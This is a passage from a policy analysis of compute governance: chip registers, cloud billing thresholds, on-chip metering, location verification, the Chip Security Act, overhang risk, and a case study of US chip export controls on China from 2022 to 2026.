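*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a less restrictive aim. States would continue developing AI but would work to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would treat advanced chips somewhat like the materials for nuclear weapons, tracking each chip and preventing smuggling. Developers would protect their models' weights and build in safeguards. The United States and China might both support this, since neither benefits if a terrorist group acquires a biological weapon.

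Tracking chips would hardly stop such a group from running a model it had downloaded or stolen. If one in a thousand chips went missing from a register of a million H100s, the missing chips could run about sixty copies of a large model, at sixteen chips each. The group could also rent chips or buy them legally. Protecting the weights therefore matters more than the register for stopping such a group.

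### Checking what chips are doing

The easiest evidence to collect is in cloud companies' billing records. If each chip averages 10^15 operations a second, 10^26 operations take about 28 million chip-hours. A provider could therefore warn a customer or ask for an explanation at 7 million chip-hours, a quarter of that total, without seeing the customer's data or code. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim that works this way. It fails if the customer splits its work among several providers that don't share information.

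Software can then help classify what the chips are doing, within the limits described earlier. A data centre's operator can also check power use, and satellites can look for heat from undeclared sites. Power use shows that a large computer is busy, but a climate simulation can use power in much the same way as AI training. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

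To find out more about a declared training run, an inspector could repeat parts of it. The developer would save the model's weights at regular intervals, along with a record of the data used in between. The inspector would choose some intervals at random, rerun them on a computer that both sides trust, and check that the results match. If 1% of the intervals were false, checking 300 of them would expose at least one with a probability of about 95%, because

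1 − 0.99^300 = 0.95

Researchers have not yet made this method secure and efficient enough for leading models. Even a perfect version would verify only the runs a developer declared, so inspectors would still need to account for every chip that could have done an undeclared run.

Metering on the chip could help with that. H100s already have counters that record how many operations they perform, but Nvidia's engineers designed them to find faults, and the chip's owner may be able to interfere with them. Ansari describes two more secure designs, neither of which has a working prototype yet. One, by Petrie, spreads up to 10,000 small security circuits across the chip. Each has an allowance that runs down as the chip works, and disables part of the chip if the allowance runs out before a regulator renews it. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 circuits would take up 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion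 transistors. The other design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case, where it checks everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This processor is easier to secure because it is all in one place, but the whole control fails if it does.

No chip can withstand every attack by a state with its own semiconductor laboratories. But opening and altering chips one at a time is slow, and a state would need to do it to thousands of them. Ansari therefore argues that the hardware should make cheating too expensive for companies and small groups, and leave traces that inspectors can find if a state cheats. Nuclear inspectors use seals on the same principle. A hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacture would be more serious, because every chip from that production run would have it.

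In-person inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors can count chips, look at the cabling, take hardware away for testing and question the staff. But they can't be everywhere, and most developers would object to foreign officials looking through their code. If two governments trusted no other method, they could switch the chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm it. Barnett calls this a last resort because it also ends all the useful work the chips do.

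### Which methods are ready

Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on compute. Some have more than one rating because a simple version is ready before a secure one.

| Readiness in April 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' records; rough power monitoring; workload classification when users cooperate; physical inspection; export controls; reporting duties |
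| Needs engineering but no new research | Identity checks on cloud customers; a chip register; location checks by software; workload classification that works on users who disguise their work |
| Needs research and development | Metering on the chip; proof of how a model was trained; off-switches; licences that the chip itself enforces |
| Speculative | Chips that begin a large run only when several governments approve; chips that can't join large clusters |

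A national regulator can already do most of what it needs to with the methods in the first two rows. Ansari's conclusion that the methods a treaty most needs are the least mature is mostly right, but slightly too pessimistic. Of the six methods Ansari puts at the core of a treaty, four still need research and development: metering, proof of training, the separate checking processor and off-switches. Governments can already inspect data centres, and already control much of the supply chain. A treaty could therefore begin with inspectors in the buildings, as Scher and colleagues suggest, and replace some of them with hardware later. The ratings are one researcher's judgement of the published literature, and companies or intelligence agencies may have got further in private.

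For the more advanced methods, Ansari relies on *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. The paper estimates that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If serious work had started in April 2026, the mechanisms would become widespread some time between late 2031 and early 2034. Ansari estimates that chip manufacturing will remain concentrated enough to impose such mechanisms until some time between 2032 and 2036. These dates are very rough, but they suggest that a delay of two or three years could matter.

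Scher and colleagues use the same 2024 estimate but are more hopeful about the second stage. They think that if governments already know where existing chips are, technicians could add monitoring to them in one or two years, without waiting for new chips to replace them. That is a good reason for governments to locate chips early, whatever they later decide to do with them.

### Finding chips after export

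One way to check a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. If the reply reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. It can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't establish where the chip is, because the network may have been busy. Ansari reports that Brass and Aarne estimated that a few dozen such servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million to run for several years.

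The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require some check of this kind on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. Accounts of that version conflict. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill's sponsors said it required location verification, while ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과* (2026) reports that it did not force companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown.

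The committee's text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Automatic location checks would meet this requirement, but so could periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that these audits need not be unannounced, so a customer might have time to prepare. The department could fix this in its rules by requiring random inspections or automatic checks.

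In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Foster has nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not comment.

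Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which reports the identity and location of chips. Nvidia will also inspect some sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, and that Nvidia has not announced penalties for customers who refuse. Even if each of those chips had as much computing power as three H100s, together they would make up only about 2% of the world's AI compute at the start of 2026.

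Nvidia's monitoring software can't switch a chip off. When the software was still voluntary, Jacobs doubted in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it would do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to use it. Making it compulsory helps with neoclouds that buy openly from Nvidia and want to keep doing so, but it helps less with buyers who get chips through an intermediary and never deal with Nvidia.

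By 4 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reports that congressional leaders had agreed to put it into the annual defence bill along with the Match Act and the AI Overwatch Act. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents to China for at least 18 months. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. If it did, the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose between tracking chips' locations and monitoring customers' inventories.

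Regulators could also get information from people, since an employee who knows that a shipment went to the wrong country may be easier to find than the chips themselves. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the fines that result from their reports. The House had not yet voted on the bill at the time of the article.

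A chip's location does not show who is using it, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out. If a Chinese company rented a chip abroad, a location check would correctly show that the chip had never left its approved data centre. The Commerce Department began to restrict such rentals in November 2026 with a rule on remote access.

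## Weighing what a control costs

A government that could locate every chip and stop every forbidden training run might still do more harm than good. It would have power over an industry that many people depend on, and it would give rivals a reason to build their own supply. It would also restrict many developers who pose no danger, and if it later lifted the control, developers might make several years of delayed progress all at once.

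### Who can refuse, and who can overrule them

Anyone who can refuse compute to others can use that power to help themselves. A cloud company that also trains models could cite safety when it turns away a competitor, and a minister could hold up a permit for a company whose owner supports the opposition. Sastry and colleagues warn that companies may capture the regulator, and that governments have often used centralised power to suppress dissent. Even without new rules, the companies that supply most compute could use their position for political ends, though they don't seem to have done so.

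A developer that Google's cloud business refuses to serve can try Amazon, and can sue if Google has broken a contract or competition law. These limits on a supplier's power are much weaker for ASML or TSMC, which customers can hardly replace. Sastry and colleagues worry that cloud companies will instead approve too many customers, because those customers pay them. They would have regulators set the conditions for access and companies enforce them. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also argues that no single company should decide the pace of AI, and that democratic governments should set the rules. Companies would still have some influence, since they can lobby whoever writes those rules.

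A democratic state answers to courts, legislators and voters, but the foreigners it cuts off have no vote. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) reports that France's AI Commission accused Executive Order 14110 of reinforcing American dominance by slowing AI development abroad. Allies that control other layers of the supply chain can restrain the state's power over foreigners by refusing to cooperate, but this does little to protect the state's own citizens. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worries that national security exemptions could move AI work from companies to the military, where there is less public oversight and more risk that somebody uses AI to seize power.

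An international body depends on its members for money and staff, so it has limited power over the strongest of them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that an international agency certify each state's AI rules, and that states without a certificate lose the right to import advanced chips. It also suggests that the United States and its allies could train frontier models together. Those states would have a commercial and military interest in how strictly the agency judged everyone else. Bostrom worries that a tightly enforced global ban leaves nowhere for development to continue, so a mistaken ban could become permanent. In the worst case, the enforcement system could become totalitarian.

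Giving several parties a veto prevents any one of them from approving a dangerous project alone, but it also lets each of them block a useful one. Plan A, a proposed agreement that would begin with the United States and China, has no global regulator. Instead, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the computing capacity the other had built under it, for example with remote off-switches. That threat would restrain both governments, but hackers could also attack the switches. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that each side would still have to trust the other's inspectors not to spy.

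Bostrom sees fewer dangers in a leading developer slowing down voluntarily. Slowing down this way requires no power over anyone else, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But leading developers are currently only a few months ahead, which limits how much they can do with their lead.

### Using the leverage or keeping it

Sastry and colleagues accept that denying chips to China strengthens its incentive to build its own supply. If China succeeded, that would end American leverage and any later agreement that relied on a shared supply chain. The best reply is that a rival may be building its own supply anyway. According to Contrary Research's *Drawing geopolitical boundaries*, China's plan to lead the world in chips, backed by a $26.1 billion state fund, dates to 2014. That was eight years before the American controls on AI chips, so the controls are responsible only for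 whatever effort China has added since.

A government with leverage can use it now or save it for a time when denial would matter more. Suppose a buyer, once cut off, would build its own supply as fast as it could, and that this would take six years. The government can cut it off today or wait five years.

| Time the buyer would take if nobody cut it off | Years of denial if the government acts now | Years of denial if it waits five years |
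|---|---|---|
| It would never build its own supply | 6 | 6 |
| 15 years | 6 | 4 |
| 6 years | 6 | 1 |

In the middle row, the buyer does a third of the work during the five years of waiting, so four years of hard work remain. Waiting gives the government two fewer years of denial, but it is still the better choice if a year of denial in the first five years is worth less than 60% of a later one. In the bottom row, the buyer is already working as fast as it can, so waiting wastes nearly all the leverage. People who recommend acting now usually assume something like the bottom row, while those who recommend waiting assume that denial would greatly speed up substitution.

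Leverage held in reserve can also deter a rival, but a threat clear enough to do so is enough to make the rival start preparing. Using the leverage briefly may weaken it less, because customers who expect supplies to return, as most of China's rare-earth customers did after 2010, have little reason to develop their own.

Better methods reduce the compute needed for a particular capability, which sets a separate deadline for any control aimed at it. In the earlier worked example, that deadline was 4.2 years if the compute needed fell threefold a year, so a government that waited five years would be too late to deny the capability.

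Denial now might also make a later agreement easier to enforce. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause agreed between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In his example, the follower would need 12 months rather than six to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it gains less from them as the gap closes. But both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, so after two years a follower that secretly resumed development would catch up in 5.7 months, leaving the leader less time to respond.

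The less time a country has to respond, the more monitoring it needs to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the cost of monitoring exceeds one country's gains from the agreement after 18.9 months. Halving that cost extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Even at the beginning, a follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, so withholding chips from it leaves more time to respond. These figures come from an illustrative scenario with assumed payoffs, and they don't account for the possibility that a country denied chips for years becomes less willing to sign any agreement.

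Governments can prepare for a chip embargo without refusing chips to anyone. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding heavy regulation of AI in the short term while building the capacity to regulate it competently if necessary. The paper discusses government regulation in general, but the same approach suits an embargo. A government could register chips, train inspectors and agree terms with its allies, and still have most of its leverage. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a similar request. In an open letter, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, which is a smaller step than a pause.

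### What happens when a cap ends

If governments capped training runs for five years, chip makers would probably keep improving chips and researchers would keep finding better methods. Barnett's catalogue suggests that caps alone would not slow new methods much. When the cap ended, developers might be able to train far more capable models within months. Safety researchers would have had no chance to study the models in between, and society would have had no time to get used to them. People who worry about this call the unused potential an "overhang".

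AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a jump requires the cap to end suddenly or developers to find a way around it, and that developers must then be able to catch up with where they would have been without it. A cap could end suddenly if the law expired, a new government repealed it, a court struck it down, or a rival's breakthrough frightened politicians into lifting the cap. Scher and colleagues' treaty might stay in force for decades, so it would produce a jump mainly if it collapsed.

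Developers might catch up only partly, because a cap limits what they learn from each large training run about how to do the next one. It also limits the revenue, the new researchers and the help with research that better models bring.

Such a jump has little historical precedent. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress. The closest match was the land speed record, which improved little between 1939 and 1963, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, which then rose very rapidly for two years but did not quite return to its earlier trend. AI Impacts suggests that jumps are rare because temporary bans tend to last or give way to other restrictions. Investors and students also leave a restricted field, and the input improves more slowly when a major customer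 stops buying.

A reader of AI Impacts' post objected that compute will keep getting cheaper whether or not governments pause AI. This objection is stronger against a cap on training than against a cap on chip production. If governments limit only training, companies can keep buying chips for inference and could switch many of them to training the day the cap ends. If governments limit chip production, companies won't have that stock, so they would have to order new chips and build data centres. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives reasons to expect that large expansions will take longer and longer.

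Estimates of how much potential would accumulate during a pause also vary widely. A commenter on the essay *Against "argument from overhang risk"* calculated that after three years the same money would buy 64 times as much compute, assuming three generations of chips, each four times better than the last. It would buy only 2.8 times as much at the rate Pilz and colleagues give, which is a doubling every two years. But if better methods also cut the compute required to a third each year, the same budget would go about 76 times as far. That figure is probably too high, because some methods help only in large training runs, which the cap would forbid.

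A pause can reduce risk overall even if progress jumps when it ends. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a scenario in which AI takes 18 months to get from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. If a developer pauses for the first 12 months while its stock of chips quadruples, his formulas imply that it then makes those 18 months of progress in about 11 months, but that the chance of catastrophe falls to about 70%, even if safety research during the pause achieves nothing. The risk falls because the developer waits with a fairly safe model and later spends less time with each of the dangerous ones. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the developer is waiting with a more dangerous model.

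This result relies on Gan's assumption that the danger of moving to a stronger model depends on how much capability rises, not on how quickly. People who worry about an overhang think speed itself is dangerous because it leaves less time to notice and correct mistakes. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* proposes starting from the view that the delay from a pause outweighs side effects such as an overhang. That is reasonable, but it matters less if governments can avoid ending the pause suddenly. AI Impacts suggests raising the cap gradually, or requiring safety audits of large runs instead of setting a cap that expires. Some people once concluded that developers should advance as fast as possible so that an overhang never forms. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the online companion to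 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this suicidal because researchers are too far from knowing how to make the AI this would produce safe.

### The burden on people who pose no danger

Export controls apply to whole countries or organisations, so they affect hospitals and universities as well as armies. Sastry and colleagues add that the controls reduce chip makers' revenue and can make researchers from some backgrounds feel they are under suspicion. Countries with young AI industries may also refuse to join a system that limits their growth. One way to reduce this burden is to offer these countries shared access to compute, as a United Nations advisory body has requested.

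Controls at home also reduce the value customers receive. In Gan's scenario, a developer that does only safety research for a year, and then puts all its spare compute into safety, serves no customers for 30 months, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, another plan reduces that loss to 4.1%, but customers still lose about half the value over the first two years.

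Monitoring also exposes secrets. If a competitor learned how much compute a developer had used for a model, it would know roughly how much it had to spend to match that model. Some developers share such details with only a few employees. A regulator that collects them becomes another target for thieves, and a leak could spread the capability that the control was meant to contain. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, and have developed equipment that confirms facts about a warhead without revealing its design. Sastry and colleagues hope that chips could eventually report only whether a computation followed the rules.

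To limit these burdens, Sastry and colleagues propose excluding small amounts of compute and chips that are not designed for AI. In 2022, AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. When they wrote in 2024, renting enough compute for 10^26 operations cost at least $100 million, so a threshold at that level affected only large companies. They would also design any monitoring to protect privacy, use compute controls only for harms too large to compensate afterwards, and review the rules at least once a year. They want laws that limit what regulators can demand and provide for public consultation, independent inspectors, protection for whistleblowers and appeals to the courts.

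Some of these safeguards conflict. If a dangerous capability takes less compute every year, regulators will have reason to lower the threshold at each annual review, until the rule covers the small users whom the exemption was supposed to protect. Sastry and colleagues accept that people will be able to do increasingly dangerous things with exempt hardware, and suggest using larger, governed systems to develop defences in time. Procedural protection is also weak in export control, where the United States has used its control over compute most. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions under it from the usual statutory rules on public consultation and judicial review.

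Bernabei and colleagues, then students at Harvard Law School, see privacy and trade secrets as the main legal obstacles to monitoring inside the chip. They ask who would do the monitoring and who would keep the results secure. In 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple help it get into a suspected terrorist's iPhone, but found another way in before the court heard the dispute. That left open whether the government can force a company to provide such access, and a law requiring monitoring features in AI chips could raise the question again.

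Bernabei and colleagues would limit these features to a few facts, such as whether a training run had passed a threshold. They also suggest collecting snapshots of the model's weights, which seems a mistake, since the weights are what a thief would most want. They expect AI companies to cooperate because the largest had already made voluntary safety commitments, but a company that accepts a voluntary commitment may still fight a legal duty in court. They do not discuss whether a cap on training would violate free speech, or whether existing statutes allow one. If a court struck down a cap on either ground, the cap could end overnight and cause the jump described above.

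### A checklist

Before choosing a control on compute, an assessor should compare it with rules on models or their uses, with liability, and with doing nothing for now.

1. **Could those responsible pay for the harm?** If so, liability is usually better, because it penalises only people who cause damage. It is little use against a pandemic, or when nobody can find the culprit.
2. **Can a regulator deal with the developers directly?** The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts five to ten American firms that build frontier AI. Rules for their models would leave other users of chips alone, but would not bind foreign developers or anyone who already has a copy of the weights.
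3. **Can tests find the danger in time?** Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan for the US government to test every frontier model before release. The testers could not block a model, and developers could release it if the tests ran late, so the rule would depend on how many models the testers could handle.
4. **Does the dangerous capability still need a lot of compute?** If not, a compute control would miss the danger, but restrictions on use, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, may still work.
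5. **Who can overrule the controller, and how does the control end?** A control without an independent appeal and a gradual exit needs a much greater danger to justify it.
6. **What would governments lose by waiting?** Doing nothing costs least while the danger is uncertain and they can still act later. But they cannot recall a published model, and chips become harder to trace once they have been resold, so a government that waits should at least keep track of both.

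## Judging whether a control worked: US chip export controls, 2022 to 2026

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. No other government has withheld compute from a rival on this scale, so the American controls are the best available test of governing AI capability through scarce inputs. After four years, people still disagree about whether the controls slowed China, pushed it to build its own supply, or let too many chips through to show anything.

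### What officials wanted

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses American exports, said in a press release that its October 2023 rules aimed to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". By December 2024 the aims were broader. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes that month's rules as an attempt to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry. In January 2026 the government loosened a restriction on selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, 2026).

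Each aim needs different evidence. China's total stock of chips is weak evidence about military advantage, because an army can take what it needs even from a shrinking total. A delay in China's advanced AI should show up in how far Chinese models trail American ones, and damage to its chip industry in how many chips it makes. Every licensed sale is a success if the aim is to keep Chinese developers on American hardware, but a setback for the other aims.

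### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how China would have fared with unrestricted access to chips. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first rule in October 2022 and set off a worldwide rush for chips, so comparing China before and after the rule mixes the effects of the controls and the boom. Comparing China with the United States doesn't isolate the effect of the controls either, because American companies would probably have outspent Chinese ones anyway. No other country is similar enough to China to serve as a comparison.

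The rules have also changed almost every year.

| Date | Change | What Chinese buyers could still get lawfully |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the fastest chips and for equipment to make advanced ones | Chips with slower links to other chips, such as Nvidia's H800 |
| October 2023 | New performance limits; licences for more countries and for Chinese-owned companies anywhere | Slower chips, such as Nvidia's H20 |
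| December 2024 | Licences for high-bandwidth memory and more equipment | The same chips as before |
| January 2025 | "Diffusion rule": worldwide licences for advanced chips and some model weights | The same, because the government never enforced the rule |
| April to July 2025 | Licences for the H20, which the government first withheld and then agreed to grant | The H20 again, from July |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 and similar chips | H200s, up to a limit |
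| November 2026 | Licences for foreign data centres that provide a lot of compute to Chinese-owned companies | Smaller amounts of rented compute; licensed H200s |

The first rule covered only chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia could slow the links and keep selling. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which were lawful when Nvidia introduced them. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that the next rule replaced the link-speed test with one for performance density, or processing power relative to chip area. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries.

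The diffusion rule would have gone furthest. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that the rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world and covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

That announcement left companies unsure which of the older restrictions still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that exporters had needed a licence since November 2023 to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies, even outside China, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that nobody knows how many chips such companies received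 in the year between the announcement and the guidance, and that the guidance did not require data centres to stop using those chips.

Permission to sell H200s could matter more than permission to sell H20s because the H200 is much more powerful. Its total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's processing power, is 15,832, compared with about 2,400 for the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers licence applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed under a set limit. According to the law firm Pillsbury, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States.

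### The rule of November 2026

BIS had long advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no chip, software or technology. In November 2026 it used its licensing of the chips to restrict Chinese companies' access to rented capacity.

Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if they know it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or a listed country, such as China, Russia or Iran, or whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips a data centre already has, if it starts using them for such customers. Several sites that pool their computing count as one. The rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems,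 such as those that suggest products in an online shop.

Suppliers have to find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre won't provide enough information about who owns the companies it serves, the rule treats the supplier as knowing that a licence is required, unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips haven't been exported.

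A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Recipients with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if their suppliers report each month what they shipped and to whom.

The rule took effect on publication, which the Bureau of Industry and Security dates to 19 November. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the same effective date. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. News reports disagreed about when the rule took effect. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported on 16 November that it had done so immediately, while Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’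 remote access* gave a delay of 90 days.

#### How much compute the limit allows

TPP multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,832, the same as the H200's. Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s, or 223 of the newer B300s.

If 750 H100s each average 40% of 10^15 operations a second, they perform 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days and 9.5 × 10^24 in a year. A Chinese company could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 on them in about four months, but a training run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. The same chips could run 46 copies of a model with a terabyte of weights.

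The limit is less than half of what the diffusion rule would have let each customer buy in a year without a licence, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls it notably low. The limit will become more generous over time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations now would take 1.1 × 10^25 two years from now, which 750 H100s could perform in 14 months.

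WilmerHale also questions whether BIS has the legal authority for the whole rule. BIS had supported a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests it thought it needed new legislation. The bill passed the House of Representatives but did not become law. BIS now interprets its 2023 rule as having always required a licence if a Chinese-owned company was the main remote user of the exported chips.

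How strict the rule is in practice will depend on how BIS decides applications, which it will review case by case. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not said what it will consider, or what happens to a data centre still waiting for an answer after 90 days.

### China's share of the world's compute

The most direct way to judge the controls is to estimate how much compute China has. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. It also reports that documented smuggling cases total nearly 300,000, about a quarter of what China bought lawfully or produced domestically. This implies that lawful purchases and domestic production provided about 1.2 million. Adding the smuggled chips brings China's total to about 1.9 million, with a range of 1.5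 to 2.8 million. Companies have sold roughly 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide since 2022, so China had between 7% and 14% of the total. The median estimate for China is only slightly more than OpenAI was using at the time.

Another estimate is higher, partly because it includes compute that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria counted chips and got about 2.7 million H100 equivalents. A colleague who didn't know his result then estimated how much compute China's AI industry would need for its work, and got 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but the colleague admits to a lot of guesswork and says both estimates could be wrong.

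Counting chips in H100 equivalents can be misleading. Both groups convert chips by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so a million H20s count as 150,000 H100s. But the H20 has more memory than the H100 and reads it slightly faster, and running a large model often depends more on memory than on arithmetic. A million H20s may therefore be worth several times 150,000 H100s for answering users' questions.

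To estimate how much the controls reduced China's share of the world's AI compute, an evaluator has to guess what that share would have been without them. Nvidia told investors in November 2023 that China and other destinations covered by the new rule had recently brought in 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If China would have kept 20% of the world's compute, a share of 9% means that the controls cut it by more than half. But American companies' spending has grown so much since then that China's share might have fallen to 12% without any controls, in which case they cut it by about a quarter. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so China has to keep acquiring more compute to maintain its share.

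### Smuggled and rented chips

Estimates of chip smuggling are based on the cases that have been discovered. Epoch AI's lower bound is close to the number of chips reported in indictments and press investigations, and the rest of its range depends on how much smuggling went undetected.

Other kinds of evidence also point to a large trade, but none measures it well. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 offers of controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It warns that the data are probably unreliable, and several advertisements could offer the same chips. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* reports that the Financial Times reviewed sales contracts and put the trade at more than $1 billion in three months of 2025.

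Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. At about $31,000 per H100, the difference would buy roughly 100,000 of them, so this one route would account for a sixth of the median smuggling estimate. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't establish it, because customs records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country.

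Errors in counting lawful chips can be as large as the number of chips smuggled. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that in April the organization corrected a double count of about a million H100 equivalents, about 1.5 times its median estimate for smuggling into China.

Even less is known about rented compute. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents from American providers. The low figure is about a third of China's own stock, and the high figure is nearly five times that stock. If the high figure is right, the controls would have done little except move the chips Chinese developers use to other countries.

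The upper figure is hard to believe. The main American providers own about 16 million H100 equivalents, and leading American developers were using 5 to 6 million of those at the end of 2025. If Chinese companies rented 9 million, only one or two million would be left for the providers' other customers and their own services. A more plausible 2 million would still double the compute available to Chinese developers, and no public record rules it out.

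### Chips and memory made in China

If the controls damaged China's chip industry, its factories should be making fewer AI chips than they would have without the controls. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output. These sources suggest that Huawei made between 200,000 and 300,000 AI chips in 2025. However, Kessler had a policy to defend, and the 2026 figure is a production plan rather than a count of chips delivered.

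A 910C has about four-fifths of the peak speed of an H100, so 600,000 of them would match about 480,000 H100s. That is about one-fourth of what Google's chips added to the world's supply in the third quarter of 2026. China's output can therefore grow quickly and still be small by world standards.

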